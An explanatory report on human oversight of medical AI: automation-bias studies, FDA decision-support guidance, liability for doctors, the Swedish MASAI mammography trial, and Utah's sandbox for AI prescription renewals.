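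The revision changed less about urgent decisions than it appears to. The FDA moved most of its discussion of urgency from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion, and the 29 January correction removed leftover wording. A program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm is still a device. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, because they have too little time to consider other information. A program that predicts heart attacks and strokes within the next 24 hours is also a device, while one that predicts "future" events may escape enforcement. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the agency does not specify where between the two the line falls. The guidance also gives more weight to the urgency of the decision than to the doctor's workload, though a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may have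 little more time to check a routine recommendation than an urgent one.

There are stronger arguments for the new approach to explanations. Developers had found the 2022 disclosure requirements very hard to meet, and a doctor is unlikely to read 40 pages of validation data between appointments. A short, well-chosen explanation could help doctors review recommendations better, but it could also omit a detail that would have revealed a problem, such as how few older patients the developer included in its tests.

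Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes it as helpful clarification but not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger see it as more deregulatory, and worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. The legal framework is largely intact, as Covington says. But for a company whose software gives a single recommendation, the FDA's decision not to enforce the rules has almost the same effect as an exemption, except that the agency can withdraw it.

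### Do doctors catch the errors?

The case for the exemption depends on doctors noticing bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 gave the wrong category on the standard scale for breast findings.

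| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists knew that their answers would not affect any patient's treatment, which may have made them less careful. But nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so they had more chances to become suspicious than in ordinary work.

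Software that reads mammograms is a regulated device. The trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, is a closer test of the written advice that the exemption covers. It enrolled 44 people, according to the registry record in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. All were doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed training in using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One group received error-free advice from a model, and the other received advice to which the researchers had added errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers, and the group that received the flawed advice scored lower.

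Training and free choice did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice, which is a problem for a law that relies on professional judgement. However, the other group had correct answers to consult, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect that help rather than harm from the bad advice. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from doctors abandoning a diagnosis they would otherwise have reached.

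Doctors can also rely too little on software. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays and found that they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Warning doctors to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them less accurate.

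### When the reviewer is weaker than the system

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call small. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate. The researchers also found no clear benefit from having the AI show its confidence or explain its answers, although the FDA's review criterion depends on explanation.

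The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many participants were not experts in the task, so the result does not apply directly to a specialist using a 2026 system. Still, the pattern has become more relevant to medicine as systems have improved. ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy* describes a US trial from late 2023 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported a median score of 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

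They had received no special training in using it, which may be part of the explanation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 60 doctors who first learned about the models' abilities and limits. Those who then had access to a model performed much better than those without one. Training may help doctors benefit from good advice, but the trial with deliberate errors suggests that it does not make them reliable at rejecting bad advice.

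A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows the largest gap between doctors and an AI system. Microsoft's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, according to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

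The study's figures show how difficult reviewing the system's answers could be, although its physicians did not do this. If a physician's chance of solving a case doesn't depend on whether the system solved it, then in 100 of the very hard cases the system would get 83 right, including about 53 that a physician working alone would miss. The physician would solve about six of the 17 that the system got wrong. When only one of the two is right, it would be the system nearly nine times out of ten. A physician who corrected all six errors but wrongly overruled the system in seven other cases would make the overall result worse. The imbalance is smaller for the emergency cases, where only the system would be right in roughly 42 and only the physician in roughly nine.

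The assumption of independence may well overstate the physician's ability to catch errors, since the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder for people too. But recognising a good diagnosis is often easier than producing one, so a reviewer might catch errors in cases they could not have solved alone.

Such a large gap in accuracy creates a problem for the exemption, which applies only if the developer does not intend doctors to rely primarily on the software. If a system is this much better than a generalist at hard diagnoses, patients with such illnesses might do better if their doctors did rely on it. A developer who openly recommended this would turn the product into a regulated device. That may be the right result, because the FDA could then demand evidence that such reliance is justified. A more awkward case arises when a developer tells doctors to use their own judgement but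 knows that most will follow the software.

Simulated cases leave out much of what a doctor does. Someone has already chosen and worded the facts, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or describe the pain badly. Published cases also end in a known diagnosis and tend to be unusual. Many patients in an ordinary clinic have nothing seriously wrong, and a system designed to find rare diseases could lead to needless and sometimes dangerous tests. Generalists would refer many of the journal's cases to a specialist or discuss them with colleagues. Above all, these cases cannot show whether patients live longer or recover sooner. Still, they give reason to doubt that a doctor's approval makes a diagnosis safer, and they suggest that a doctor may add more by checking the information entered into the system than by questioning its answer.

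### Asking for the doctor's opinion first

Having doctors commit to their own diagnosis before they see the software's answer might keep them from anchoring on it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians and a specially configured chatbot. Clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first averaged 85% accuracy, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average accuracy with conventional resources was 75%, and the AI alone scored about 90%.

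In this trial, the AI's advice helped whether doctors gave their own opinion before or after seeing it, but asking for their opinion first brought no extra accuracy. This is limited evidence against asking first, because most of the AI's advice was right and clinicians who followed it did well. An independent first opinion should matter most when the advice is wrong, so a fair test would include enough wrong advice to measure those cases separately. An independent opinion also leaves a record of how often the doctor and the software disagree, which a hospital could use to monitor both.

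A different approach is to tell doctors when to be suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined two prompts. According to a registry entry reproduced by Clinical Trials Finder under the same title, the researchers planned to recruit 50 participants, give them a baseline figure for the model's accuracy, and add a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signals' value depends on their accuracy. A green signal beside a wrong answer could make the doctor less likely to catch the mistake than no signal at all.

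### Whether doctors lose their skills

A reviewer who performs well when a hospital installs the software may get worse over time. Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade when automation took over their work. A Polish study offers the first notable evidence of this among doctors using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In these examinations, doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The centres then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

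The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The measured fall was six percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they were not trainees who had never learned the skill.

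The study shows that detection fell, but not that lost skill caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the period, and the patients may have differed between the earlier and later periods. Even examinations *with* AI in the later period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. Since randomised trials have generally found that such AI increases detection, something else may have changed at the centres, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time for doctors with such long experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the software, which would be easier to reverse.

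Either explanation matters if a hospital counts on doctors as a backup. A hospital could follow Bainbridge's advice and schedule regular work without the software, and the Polish centres' alternating dates show that this is practical. But patients examined on those days would not get the software's help.

### Who is liable

No federal statute specifies who is liable when a doctor follows bad software advice or rejects good advice. State malpractice law generally requires a patient to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused an injury as a result. Courts have traditionally defined that standard largely by what competent doctors in the same field customarily do, which expert witnesses explain to the jury. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, endorsed a broader test of reasonable care that treats custom as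 important but not conclusive evidence. State courts can choose whether to adopt this test.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what the traditional rule implies for AI advice.

| The AI recommends | The doctor | Likely position if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows | Not liable, even if the advice was wrong for this patient |
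| Standard care | Rejects it and does something unusual | Liable |
| Unusual care | Follows | Liable if the advice was wrong |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives standard care | Not liable, even if the advice was right |

On this analysis, doctors are safest using AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. That protects patients from eccentric advice but discourages doctors from accepting unusual advice that is correct, which is where a superior system would help most. If using AI became standard practice, however, a doctor who ignored a well-established system might be the one departing from the standard.

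Juries may be more willing to excuse a doctor for following AI advice than the traditional legal rule would suggest. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received AI advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected it.

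Mock jurors are less forgiving of a doctor who overrules an AI that turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent harm. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% did, a difference small enough to be chance. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had reported none, 73% did. A second case, about a missed lung cancer, produced a similar pattern.

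The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but in some the software's output was evidence against the radiologist. Knowing this gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful flags, because a needless second scan seldom leads to a lawsuit, while a missed bleed may. Fear of liability would then reinforce automation bias. In the brain-bleed story, the effect of this evidence largely disappeared when participants also learned how often the AI's flags were false alarms, so a hospital that records those rates could help its radiologists defend a reasonable disagreement.

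These experiments measure reactions to a short story. A real jury hears experts from both sides, receives instructions from a judge and must deliberate. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury decides them. The findings are therefore better evidence of what might frighten a doctor or an insurer than of how a trial would end. Court decisions are scarce, so the case law review in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) relies mainly on disputes over older kinds of software.

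### Licensing boards and software companies

A doctor may also have to answer to the state medical board, which can restrict or revoke a licence even if no patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, states in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting them. This advice does not bind individual boards. It is reasonable when the doctor has a real choice and a usable explanation, but harsher when the hospital has built the software into every patient record and allows a few minutes for each patient.

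Patients can also sue the hospital, which is generally liable for negligent employees and may itself be at fault if it chose or maintained the software badly. Suing the developer is harder, partly because American courts have not settled whether software is a "product" under product liability law. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which many states apply to drugs and medical devices, a manufacturer can also meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. The developer of an exempt program could plausibly cite the doctor's role both to avoid FDA review and to argue in court that the doctor should have caught the error. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although a developer that hid a known weakness would struggle to use this defense.

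Generative AI, which produces text or other content and can respond to almost any question, has sharpened the dispute. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), its main idea is to rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Functions supervised by a clinician rank below autonomous ones, so a doctor's presence would still lower a product's assessed risk. But the FDA also suggests testing whether the way a product communicates encourages automation bias, which would provide some of the evidence about reviewers that the 2016 exemption does not require.

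The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included groups representing hospitals and doctors, which asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The argument is sound for errors that only the maker could have found, such as a model that does badly with a rare blood type, although the groups have an obvious interest in making it. It is weaker when a doctor ignores a clear warning or enters the wrong patient's results. Even if the FDA agreed, it could make developers accountable only to the agency. State courts would still decide whether an injured patient can recover money from the doctor.

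## AI and radiologists in Swedish breast cancer screening

Most of the American experiments gave doctors a limited set of test cases, but researchers in Sweden used real patients to test a division of work between AI and radiologists in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, or breast X-ray, as usual. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

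### Why two radiologists read each scan

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists review them and decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that double reading doubles the labour even though the vast majority of scans are negative.

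In Skåne, the southern region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. The two may therefore make some of the same mistakes, as may the two reviewers of a face match under the AI Act. The AI might have had to match a higher standard in a programme where the two radiologists read mammograms separately.

### How the score divided the work

The researchers used Transpara, a Dutch program that gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The researchers had calibrated the program to give about a tenth of scans the top score, but only 7.2% received it, so more than nine in ten women had a single human reader. The program produced no score for 368 women, and two radiologists read their scans, as in ordinary screening. This follows Bainbridge's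 advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

For scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the scan without these marks before switching them on, which is a mild form of asking for the doctor's opinion first. But they could see the score from the start, because Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. The researchers expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew that cancer was rare among the scans they were reading, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common.

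| Decision in the AI group | Who or what determined it |
|---|---|
| Whether one or two radiologists read the scan | The AI's score |
| Which areas to mark as suspicious | The AI |
| Whether to recall the woman or clear her | A radiologist |
| Whether to send the scan to a consensus meeting | A radiologist |
| Whether to repeat a poor-quality image | A radiologist |
| Whether to recall a woman because of a symptom she reported | A radiologist |

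At least one radiologist read every scan. If the score was low, the second reading could be skipped, but the first radiologist could still get a second opinion by sending the scan to a consensus meeting.

Radiologists could overrule the AI, and often did. They were told to recall women with roughly the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. This figure alone is not enough to judge whether they were right not to recall the other 400.

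### Cancers found and work saved

| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the work, but at their assumed rate of 50 scans an hour per radiologist, this would have saved about 970 hours.

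Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group (31) than in the other group (40). That difference may well be due to chance, but it is a reason to check whether the software gives these tumours low scores.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

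The number of cancers found at screening excludes those that screening missed. If nobody sees a woman's tumour, she counts as healthy until it causes symptoms. An *interval cancer* is a cancer doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. They matter most for safety because they include cases where the AI gave a low score and the only radiologist to read the mammogram saw nothing wrong.

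Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of error because some tumours become visible only after the scan. In earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, and the researchers decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the other group (about 93). The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported method passed because 18% is below the 20% limit. The trial did not show that the method prevents interval cancers, because a difference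 of 11 women could easily be chance. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a European expert panel also describes the reduction as non-significant.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the other group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have produced groups with nearly the same number. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding those early could help. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary.

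The expert panel thinks the additional cancers suggest a real benefit. This view is supported by the fact that the AI group had no more of the least aggressive *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help to settle whether the benefit is real, because earlier detection should lead to fewer advanced cancers in those rounds. Until then, the AI group's higher *sensitivity*, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found (80.5% against 73.8%), is also uncertain evidence of benefit, because finding a harmless cancer raises that share as much as finding a dangerous one.

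### Other software, other radiologists, other countries

MASAI tested one version of one program, on one make of X-ray machine, with 16 radiologists at a single reading centre. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the rules barred anyone with two years or less from reading alone. Less experienced radiologists tend to raise more false alarms and might find it harder to disagree with the program's score. Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards, so the balance between cancers found and false alarms could differ elsewhere.

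Results from one AI program may not apply to another, or even to the same program in a new place. After testing Google's system on old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, researchers ran it at 12 screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the system's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In a system like MASAI's, a badly set threshold would assign a single reader to the wrong women's mammograms. A larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is now testing whether AI can replace the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

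The Swedish trial cannot show whether radiologists found the additional cancers because of the AI's marks, the influence of its score or the extra attention given to the riskiest scans. It also cannot show how radiologists will behave after years of good results. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance and automation bias. The trial's radiologists, apart from the lead researcher, did not learn the early results until enrolment had ended. Radiologists who adopt the system today can read that it works, and may check it less carefully as a result.

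### Scans that no radiologist reads

In the safety analysis of MASAI's first 80,000 women, 30,464 scans in the AI group scored 7 or below. Radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one in every 5,000 scans. At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist would read for about 100 hours to find each cancer, but people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour. Leaving these scans to the AI would have cut the radiologists' remaining readings by about two-thirds.

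*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish simulation, published in 2020, that sent low-scoring scans to a "no radiologist" stream. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that such schemes would automatically clear 20% to 70% of scans.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the idea on 31,301 women with the same version of Transpara. The AI strategy counted low-risk scans as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Every woman also had standard double reading, so nobody's care depended on the software alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to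 5.5%, or about seven more women per 1,000, and failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase in recalls.

The best argument for removing the human reader is that radiologists miss cancers too. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a summary by the company that makes Transpara, states that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers in Córdoba and standard reading missed 54. Neither number includes cancers not yet found, and the trial's abstract gives no interval-cancer results comparable to MASAI's. Still, if these figures are correct, requiring two radiologists to read every scan would delay diagnosis for some women. A programme could also use the time saved to examine women with symptoms sooner.

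One argument against letting AI alone read low-scoring scans is that radiologists found cancers in six Swedish women whose scans had low scores. Without a radiologist's reading, these women would have had to wait for symptoms or the next screening. Radiologists also consider information that is not in the image. Among the MASAI scans that scored 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls followed a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump. If AI alone read these scans, screening programmes would need another way to catch such cases.

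It is also hard to notice when the software gets worse. Suppose a programme had radiologists check a random 5% of the low-scoring scans. In a group the size of MASAI's, they would read about 1,500 scans and find 0.3 cancers on average. Even if the number of missed cancers tripled, the sample would probably contain only one or none. Monitoring the spread of scores would be quicker. Without waiting for any diagnoses, MASAI's researchers could see that 7.2% of scans had received the top score, instead of the intended 10%. That check can reveal a shift in the scores, but not a type of tumour that the software has always overlooked.

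On this evidence, letting AI clear scans alone is promising but less well supported than MASAI's arrangement, in which a radiologist read every scan. MASAI's arrangement is also supported by interval-cancer results.

### Who answers for a cancer missed after a low score

In MASAI, a radiologist made the final decision on every scan. Lång and colleagues describe this as a practical way to meet established medicolegal requirements and contrast it with the "ethical and legal uncertainties" of using AI as a standalone reader.

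Patients in Sweden usually don't have to prove that a particular radiologist was negligent to get compensation. Care providers must carry patient insurance, which broadly covers a missed diagnosis if an experienced specialist would have made the correct one. A low AI score should not defeat the claim if such a specialist would have seen the tumour.

Compensation does not settle who is accountable for having only one radiologist read that woman's mammogram. The radiologist did not choose this; whoever ran the screening programme adopted the threshold, and the company designed the score. If a second radiologist would probably have caught the cancer, blaming only the first would resemble Elish's moral crumple zone.

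Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist* describes how Capio Sankt Göran, a Stockholm hospital, has already replaced one of its two readers with AI in routine screening. Capio states that the algorithm makes no diagnosis and takes no decisions, because at least two radiologists discuss every scan flagged by either the AI or the human reader and decide whether to recall the woman. But if neither flags the scan, the hospital clears her without discussion, relying on one human reading and the AI's result in place of a second radiologist's opinion.

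If no radiologist reads the scan, responsibility shifts towards the organisation that chose to rely on the software. ScreenPoint Medical cautions that decisions about patients should not be based solely on Transpara's analysis, and that its European certificate does not cover AI-only clearance. A clinic that used Transpara this way would find it harder to blame the manufacturer for a missed cancer, and once the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, it could also breach the duty to follow the provider's instructions. The Spanish researchers called for further study of the legal and safety questions, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A screening programme that adopts their method would need to name in advance the person or body that sets the threshold and is responsible for it.

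## Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions

In the Swedish and Spanish trials, at least one radiologist looked at each woman's scan. In the United States, patients have been able to get one kind of medical result without a clinician interpreting it since April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy. This disease of the blood vessels in the retina can cause blindness. Staff in a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software produces either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

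Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company behind the test, published its main trial with colleagues in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). The 25 people it missed were about 4% of those advised to return in a year.

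The company accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the test as directed. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't check the software's answer, so it would make little sense to hold that doctor responsible for it. The doctor could still be at fault for other mistakes, such as never arranging the referral. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for its failures.

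IDx-DR is limited to one narrow question, and its maker had to run a trial before selling it. Utah has since let an AI system perform a much broader task, and most of the evidence about its safety comes from patients already using it.

### A sandbox for AI

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under supervision while the government suspends some of the rules that would otherwise forbid the test. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024 and put a new office within the state's commerce department in charge of it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists the office's aims as learning about AI, protecting the public and fostering innovation. The last two can conflict, because the office judges whether trials are safe but exists partly to make them possible.

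The argument for a sandbox is that a supervised trial gives lawmakers evidence before they rewrite medical licensing rules that were written for people. Meanwhile, the patients in the trial bear the risk. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill for a federal sandbox that would allow waivers lasting up to ten years.

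Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video consultations, applied to use Utah's sandbox for prescription renewals. On 23 and 24 October 2025, it signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines doctors and other licensed workers. The signed text is the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, despite the word "draft" in its title.

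The company's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those are good results, but they concern people with new complaints, and judging whether a drug is still right for someone who has taken it for three years is a different task.

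Utah announced the trial on 6 January 2026. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law described the principle as "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgement instead of replacing it. The agreement, however, sets out how the trial can move to renewals that no doctor sees.

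### How a request works

For example, a woman in rural Utah may have run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. She opens an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside service verifies her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug, the dose and her name. If it cannot match these details to her identity, it rejects the request and gives her an email address for technical support.

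Next, the system searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes her case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks her other medicines for interactions and asks whether she has had the blood tests that people on her drug should have.

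The AI then applies clinical guidelines. If it approves, her pharmacy receives a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If her case is complicated, falls outside the guidelines or raises a safety concern, a doctor decides. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an approved list. The service costs her $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

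Pharmacists provide a further check, as Doctronic must label each renewal as AI-generated and the pharmacist may refer any renewal to one of the company's doctors. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only licensed professional certain to handle each one before the patient gets the drug. Pharmacists are well placed to notice a dangerous combination of medicines, but they usually cannot see whether a patient's kidneys have got worse.

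### Three phases of review

Human review decreases in three steps. The thresholds below come from part 3C of the proposal attached to the agreement, though press accounts give different ones.

| Phase | Patients | What the company's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
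| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In phase one, a human is in the loop. In phase two, a doctor can still correct a mistake, but the woman may already have taken the tablets. In phase three, a doctor will probably never see her renewal. If the AI wrongly renewed 20 prescriptions in a month, reviewers who sampled 5–10% of renewals would come across one or two of the mistakes on average. Sampling at that rate can reveal a common fault but does little to protect an individual patient.

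Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, reports that the first two thresholds apply separately to each class of medicines. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so separate counts would require at least 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. The signed text counts patients without dividing them by drug, but the office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so both versions could have been correct at different times.

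The first phase is too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of its 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or about one patient in 80. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the highest plausible rate would be about one in 400. The proposal lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach before moving on. The state has since said that the company must show consistent safety first, which leaves officials to judge whether it has.

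The argument for withdrawing review is still reasonable, because a doctor who has to approve every renewal saves almost no time, and saving doctors' time is one of the main purposes of the trial. Doctors who approve hundreds of mostly correct renewals may also stop reading them closely. Withdrawing review gradually at least produces some evidence before patients depend on the AI alone.

### Which rules the state set aside

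Utah made three main concessions, set out in Schedule A of the agreement. The licensing division will not treat the AI's renewals as practising medicine without a licence. It will accept the chatbot's questions and escalation rules in place of some of the duties that the state's telehealth law puts on clinicians. Doctronic also does not have to keep each patient's medical record and make it available to the patient, as a telehealth provider normally must. However, the system logs its decisions and privacy law still applies, so a patient may be able to get some of this information in other ways.

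The most unusual clause protects the doctor whose name goes on the prescription. The licensing division will not discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. Medical boards elsewhere expect doctors who use AI to be able to explain why they followed it, but Utah's clause protects a named prescriber who never considered the renewal. A doctor who reviews a renewal in phase one has arguably done more than serve as the named prescriber, so the clause may not protect them.

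The state will not punish a doctor for a decision the AI made, which avoids one version of Elish's moral crumple zone but also removes one of the people who would normally have to account for the decision. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, but the company holds no medical licence that a board could take away. The state's main sanction is to end the agreement, which either side can do at any time and for any reason.

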